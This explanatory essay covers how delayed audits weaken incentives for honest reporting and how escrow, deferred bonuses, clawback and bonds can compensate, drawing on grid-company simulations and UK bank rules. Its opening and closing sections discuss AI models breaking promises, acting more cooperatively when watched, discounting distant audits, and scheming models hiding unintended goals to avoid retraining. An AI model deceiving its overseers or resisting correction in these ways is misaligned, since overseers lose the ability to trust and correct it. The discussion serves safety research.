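
Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied punishment in a game where five copies of a model could keep tokens or put them into a shared pool. In some versions, a manager saw each contribution and could punish players immediately. Grok 3 contributed in 16 percent of rounds without a manager and 100 percent with one. But the players with a manager could also talk to each other, and in another experiment talking alone had raised Grok 3's rate to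 95 percent. Qwen Plus broke many of its promises with or without a manager, so punishment did not clearly make it more honest. Most models broke slightly more promises when punishment was anonymous.

None of these studies varied the time between the answer and the audit. A direct test would give a model the same questions, audit probability and penalty each time, and change only whether the audit comes tonight, in six months or in two years.

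Such a test would also have to specify who bears the penalty. The engineering firm will probably still exist in two years, but most of the models in the table above were retired within that time. A model that has learned how soon developers retire their models could treat an audit in two years as no threat to itself, even if it discounts the future very little. The experimenters could compare prompts in which the penalty falls on the model, its successor or the user who relied on the answer. If only the penalties on the model lose their effect with delay, its short service life would be a more likely explanation than discounting.

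## How can rewards be arranged so that a late check still counts?

A late penalty deters less largely because the gain from a false report comes first. The engineering firm collects its 10 soon after it pads the statement but faces the penalty two years later, so it discounts the penalty but not the gain. An authority that can't check sooner can hold the reward in escrow until someone has verified the report or the date for checking has passed.

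Suppose the government holds back 10 from the firm's bill for two years. If nobody audits the statement, the firm gets the 10 at the end. If an audit finds the padding, the firm loses the 10 and pays a further penalty, L. Both outcomes are now two years away, so padding stops paying when

δ^T × p × L ≥ δ^T × (1 − p) × g.

If the reward is held in escrow until the check, the discount δ^T applies equally to the reward and the penalty L, so it cancels out. With an audit probability of 0.1, L has to be 90, whether the check comes at once or after ten years. Without escrow, at a discount rate of 30 percent a year, the necessary penalty was 169 for a check after two years and 371 for one after five.

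Escrow also makes part of the loss easier to collect, because the government still has the money. Lost evidence remains a problem if the firm gets its 10 even when no check happens. The government could instead release the money only after a check confirms the report. That would give the firm a reason to keep its records, but honest firms would have to wait longer for their money whenever the auditors caused a delay.

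### Electricity reports in China

Often only part of the gain from a report can be held back until the report is checked. *Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how much escrow helps in that case. Chinese provincial grid companies report how much they contribute to shared goals, such as coordinating renewable power across provinces. The metering and settlement records that could confirm these reports arrive later, so a company can earn credit for an inflated claim in the meantime.

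Under the proposed scheme, a shared ledger stores each report with its date, a digital signature and the date its check is due. The reporting company receives part of its reward at once, and the rest goes into escrow. If an audit finds that the company exaggerated by more than a small tolerance, the company forfeits the escrow and pays a penalty proportional to the excess. Its credit score also falls, which reduces its later rewards.

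In this model, F is the penalty per unit of exaggeration and w is the reward per unit. B is the most that a unit of exaggeration can bring the company in any other way, and q is the share of the reward in escrow. Leaving out the credit score, a company has no reason to exaggerate beyond the tolerance if

δ^T × p × F ≥ B + w × (1 − q) + δ^T × q × w × (1 − p).

The left side is the expected penalty. The right side is the sum of the other gain, the immediate reward, and the escrowed reward, which the company gets later unless an audit catches it. The table shows the smallest F that satisfies the condition when w = 1, B = 0.1 and p = 0.2.

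| Share of reward in escrow | δ^T = 0.8 | δ^T = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Half | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| All | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Without escrow, halving the weight of later consequences doubles the necessary penalty F, but with full escrow it raises F by only 14 percent. The 14 percent increase comes entirely from B, the gain that nobody can hold back, such as prestige or an advantage in another negotiation. If B were zero, F would be 4 at any delay under full escrow.

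F stays that high because escrow doesn't raise a low audit probability. When auditors check one report in five, four out of five exaggerated reports still earn the full reward. If every report is checked, full escrow removes the whole reward for exaggerating, and F only has to cover B. Forecasts come close to this case, because events eventually settle most of them without an auditor having to select them.

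The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. It accounts only for the gain from exaggerating a little more, but a company that crosses the tolerance risks its whole escrow, including the part it honestly earned. For example, if a company's true contribution is 0.5, everything is in escrow, δ^T = 0.8, and there is no tolerance or penalty, an honest report is worth 0.40 to it. Reporting 0.6 is worth less, at 0.39, but reporting 0.8 is worth more, at 0.54. Forfeiture alone therefore deters small exaggerations, but the penalty is needed to deter large ones.

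Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on 100 simulated companies over 72 periods and repeated the simulation 500 times. Auditors checked 70 percent of reports after one period, half of each report's reward was held in escrow, and δ was 0.9. With the full scheme, 99.8 percent of reports stayed within the tolerance, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent when nobody checked them. The ledger made no difference by itself, because in this model a record affects a company's payoff only if someone acts on it.

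Compliance was 100 percent with no delay, 99.0 percent with a delay of two periods and 96.7 percent with a delay of three. Reducing the audit probability lowered compliance much more, to 87 percent at a probability of 0.5 and 45 percent at 0.3. But a delay of three periods at δ = 0.9 reduces the weight of a penalty by only 27 percent, so the simulation provides little evidence about very long delays.

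The other gain was too large for the condition to hold in roughly a quarter of the simulated companies, judging by the ranges from which Zhang and colleagues drew them. Nearly all of these companies complied anyway, because they stood to lose the whole escrow and exaggerating itself reduced their payoff. But each simulated company chose whatever maximised its payoff, so the results confirm the arithmetic and don't show how real managers would respond. The main results also don't separate the effect of escrow from the effects of audits, penalties and credit scores.

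### What the wait costs honest reporters

Delaying part of a reward also makes honest companies wait for their money. In the simulation, the companies' average payoff was 0.533 under the full scheme, compared with 0.616 when the regulator checked their electricity deliveries but not their reports. The wait explains only about 0.004 of that difference, because the reward was small and half of it arrived just one period late. Much of the rest is profit that companies made by exaggerating when their reports weren't checked.

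Escrow costs far more when waits are longer and sums are larger. To a firm that discounts at 30 percent a year, 100 held in escrow for two years is worth 59 at the start. The government would have to pay the firm 169 after two years to match the value of 100 today. Paying interest of 5 percent a year would raise the value of the escrowed 100 only to 65. If the government held back only the 10 that might be padding, an honest firm would lose about 4.

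A firm with other customers may refuse such a contract. Firms short of cash would probably leave first, and they are not necessarily the dishonest ones. For example, a small honest firm that borrows at 30 percent may withdraw while a large firm that pads its bills and borrows at 5 percent stays.

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyses this trade-off for an employer whose employee takes an action with consequences that emerge only over time. Waiting to pay gives the employer better information about what the employee did, but it also costs more, because the employee is more impatient than the employer and may need the money for living expenses.

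A simplified example shows how the two forces produce a best delay. A careful loan officer's loans have a 2 percent chance each year of causing a serious loss, and a careless officer's loans have a 10 percent chance. Being careful costs the officer effort worth 1. The bank pays a bonus after a fixed number of years, provided no serious loss has appeared. To make care worthwhile, the bonus has to satisfy

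δ^T × (0.98^T − 0.90^T) × bonus ≥ 1.

The last two columns of the table give the average cost of the smallest sufficient bonus to a bank that doesn't discount the future.

| Years until the bonus | Careful officer gets it | Careless officer gets it | Cost if officer's δ = 0.9 | Cost if officer's δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 92% | 66% | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 87% | 48% | 4.7 | 10.6 |
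| 10 | 82% | 35% | 5.0 | 16.2 |

After one year, nearly every careless officer still has a clean record, so the bank must offer a huge bonus to make being careful worthwhile. After ten years, the records of careful and careless officers differ a great deal, but officers give little weight to a bonus that far away. The delay that costs the bank least is about seven years for the more patient officer and four for the less patient one.

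In an earlier draft, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) found that the best delay is shorter when the employee could earn more elsewhere. Intuitively, the bank then has to pay more to keep the officer, and a bigger bonus encourages care even when the bank knows less about the loans.

The best form of payment also depends on how the employee feels about risk. According to a later version of the theory, *Only time will tell* (2019), an impatient employee who doesn't mind risk should receive a bonus on at most two dates, and only for the best possible record. Most people do mind risk, and an all-or-nothing payment after seven years would worry them. For them, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) recommend payments on more dates, with a better record required for the same pay as time passes.

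### Bankers' bonuses

A banker can earn a bonus on a loan years before the loan goes bad, so many regulators require banks to defer part of each bonus. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks as part of the Bank of England, writes these rules with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Before October 2025, some senior managers had to wait up to seven years for their full bonus. Part of it could then be subject to a further retention period of 6 to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

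The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for all the senior and risk-taking staff it covers. The regulators based this partly on an internal analysis of how long bad outcomes take to surface after the decisions that led to them. In recent years, 70 percent surfaced within four years, but less than half within three. One bank or industry group had argued for a three-year minimum, saying that most problems appear by then.

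The PRA (2025) requires banks to defer at least 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a large bonus and 60 percent of anything above that. For a £1 million bonus, this comes to £468,000, which the bank may pay in four equal yearly instalments of £117,000, starting one year after the award. Gradual payment makes the wait easier to bear, but after three years the bank holds only one instalment, or 12 percent of the bonus, when more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to surface.

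Clawback, the recovery of bonuses already paid, lets some late checks count. Banks must be able to recover bonuses for at least seven years after the award, and can extend this to at least ten years for senior managers if an investigation has begun. They must make all reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or if the bank suffers a material failure of risk management. They must also freeze bonus instalments while they investigate the person due to receive them.

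Clawback is a weaker tool than deferral because the bank has to recover money it has already paid. The banker has had the money for years and may have spent it or moved abroad, and the bank may have to go to court. When the Bank of England introduced the seven-year clawback period in 2014, some respondents also warned that adding clawback to deferral would discourage banks from deferring bonuses for longer. The final rule therefore counted the seven years from the award, so that longer deferral did not lengthen the total period in which a banker could lose the bonus.

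The reasons for the 2025 change closely fit the theory of Hoffmann and colleagues. The regulators wanted UK banks to be able to compete for staff with banks in countries with shorter deferral periods, which give staff a better outside option. The regulators also let banks pay interest or dividends on deferred bonuses, so staff lose less by waiting.

The PRA's figures leave out problems that nobody has found yet, so the true share that surfaces within four years is probably below 70 percent. The figures also record only when problems came to light. They don't measure whether deferred pay made bankers more careful.

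### When future business is at stake

A customer who deals with the same firm every year can discipline it without holding any money back, because the firm risks losing future contracts. Suppose an honest contract earns the firm v = 10 a year, and padding would add g = 10. The customer always discovers padding, but only K years later, and then ends the relationship. A firm that starts to pad can therefore pad K + 1 bills before the customer reacts. Honesty pays better in the long run if

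δ^(K+1) ≥ g/(g + v).

Here the right side is 0.5. A firm that discounts at 5 percent a year stays honest with a delay of up to 13 years. At 30 percent, it stays honest with a one-year delay but not a two-year one.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove a much more general result. Economists had long known that sufficiently patient people can sustain cooperation in repeated dealings if they promptly learn what the others did. Fudenberg and colleagues show that they can also do so when the news comes late, as long as the delay has a known upper limit of K periods.

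Their proof divides the relationship into K + 1 threads. With a delay of at most two years, the first thread contains years 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second years 2, 5 and 8, and the third years 3, 6 and 9. In year 4, the customer responds only to what the firm did in year 1, which everyone knows by then. Each thread works like a relationship without any delay, except that three years pass between dealings. The parties therefore have to be patient enough that δ³ is as high as δ would need to be if news were immediate. At a discount rate of 5 percent, δ³ is 0.86, but at 30 percent it is only 0.46.

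The argument works only if each piece of news is dated, so that the parties know which year it concerns. In Fudenberg and colleagues' example, two friends send each other gifts by post, and the postmark gives the date. A customer who learned only that the firm had padded a bill at some point would not know which thread the news belonged to.

The simple proof no longer works if the delay has no upper limit or if some news never arrives. The firm then can't tell what the customer has seen, and a customer who has seen no evidence of a dishonest bill may not know whether the bill was honest or the evidence is still on its way. Fudenberg and colleagues extend their result to some of these cases, for example when the parties can talk to each other every period. The parties then wait to respond until the news has very probably reached everyone.

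These theorems show that honesty is possible among patient people, but they don't guarantee it. An example in *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) shows that, at a given level of patience, a delay can still rule out some cooperative arrangements.

Repeated dealings also give a weaker incentive to report honestly when the relationship is likely to end for other reasons. If the firm discounts at 5 percent but there is a one in ten chance each year that the work will end, the longest delay at which it stays honest falls from 13 years to three. On its last contract before closing, it has no future business to lose. Escrow still works in that case because the firm's owners will want the money even after it closes.

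### Partial checks, provisional payments and bonds

Some evidence usually arrives long before the final verification. Zhang and colleagues' scheme updates a company's credit score as soon as metering records confirm what it delivered, while its other claims stay pending. An early check can be useful even if it catches less padding than a later audit would. If the penalty is the same and a firm discounts at 30 percent a year, a quick check that catches padding just under 3 percent of the time after a month deters it about as much as a full audit that catches it 10 percent of the time after five years.

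Reporters may learn what the quick check covers and evade it. If it only compares the total with the attached invoices, a firm that wants to pad its bill will attach false invoices. An authority can limit this by varying what it checks early and keeping some chance of a full audit later.

Another option is to pay on a provisional score and correct the payment after verification. Reporters like this because they don't have to wait, but it brings back the delay between gain and penalty. A firm that receives 10 now for a false report and must return 10 in two years has in effect taken an interest-free loan. At an annual discount rate of 30 percent, that loan is worth 4.1 to the firm even if the authority is certain to catch the false report.

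The scheme for Chinese grid companies combines provisional scores with escrow. A pending claim can count toward a provisional reward, but it can't raise the company's long-term credit score until an audit confirms it. Without that restriction, a company could use one unverified claim to earn better terms on the next.

A bond is a sum that the reporter deposits in advance and loses if a check finds the report false. It can be larger than the reward, and it is useful when the reporter might later be unable to pay a fine. But a bond doesn't postpone the gain from a false report, so discounting still weakens the deterrent. If the engineering firm collects its 10 at once and discounts at 30 percent a year, a two-year bond without interest has to be 169, the same as the fine. Tying up that sum costs an honest firm 69 in present value, far more than the 10 it could gain by lying. If the audit probability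 were 0.5 instead of 0.1, a bond of 34 would be enough, and it would cost the firm 14. Bonds and escrow are therefore much cheaper for honest reporters when checks are more likely.

All of these arrangements need a record that ties each verdict to the right report. Zhang and colleagues' ledger also fixes the tolerance, the penalty and the audit probability before anyone reports, so that neither side can change the terms later. The ledger can't show whether a meter reading was correct, so if the people who supply the readings collude, it will preserve a false record.

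Finally, the authority can draw and announce the audit sample on the day of the report, then immediately release the escrow for all the other reports. With an audit probability of 0.1, nine out of ten honest firms would not have to wait for their money. This weakens deterrence, because a dishonest firm that is not drawn also gets its money at once. In the example at the start of this section, the further penalty L would have to rise from 90 to 152 for a two-year delay at 30 percent.

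Keeping the draw secret avoids that and leaves cheaters in suspense, though laboratory evidence is mixed on whether suspense makes people more honest. The authority could also draw the sample early without announcing it, so it only has to copy the chosen firms' records immediately.

### Promised rewards for AI systems

A developer training a language model can apply the same idea by leaving an answer out of training until it has been verified. A provisional reward, such as one based on another model's judgment, would reinforce whatever behavior earned it, and any correction would come months later.

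In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris discuss making deals with models that might have goals their developers did not intend. The developer would offer such a model something it wants in return for revealing its goals or working honestly. The developer may be unable to tell today whether the disclosure is true, but later overseers with better tools might be able to check it and could give the reward then.

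The timing here is the reverse of the padded bill. An honest disclosure may immediately set back the model's goals, since the developer might retrain or withdraw the model, while the reward comes years later. Delay therefore weakens the reward for honesty. The developer can't fix this by withholding the gain from lying, because that gain is not being retrained or withdrawn.

The promise also has to be believable. Developers routinely test models with invented scenarios, so a model has good reason to treat an offer of payment as another test. It can't go to court if the developer breaks the promise, and the people who made the promise may leave before payment is due. If a model estimates a 5 percent chance of payment, the reward has to be worth at least 20 times what the model loses by disclosing, before any discounting. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposes that developers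 adopt explicit policies on when they will not deceive their models, so that at least some of their statements deserve trust. A third party could also hold the promised money in trust to protect it from a later change of management.

Even a credible promise has no effect unless the model wants something that people can provide and will still want it when the promise comes due, by which time the model may be out of service. Language models make unstable choices between imaginary payments, so those choices are weak evidence that models have such lasting wants. Developers could start with small promises that come due within months and publish whether they kept them. Later models could learn about that record from their training data, whereas they could not yet check whether a promise about the distant future had been kept.
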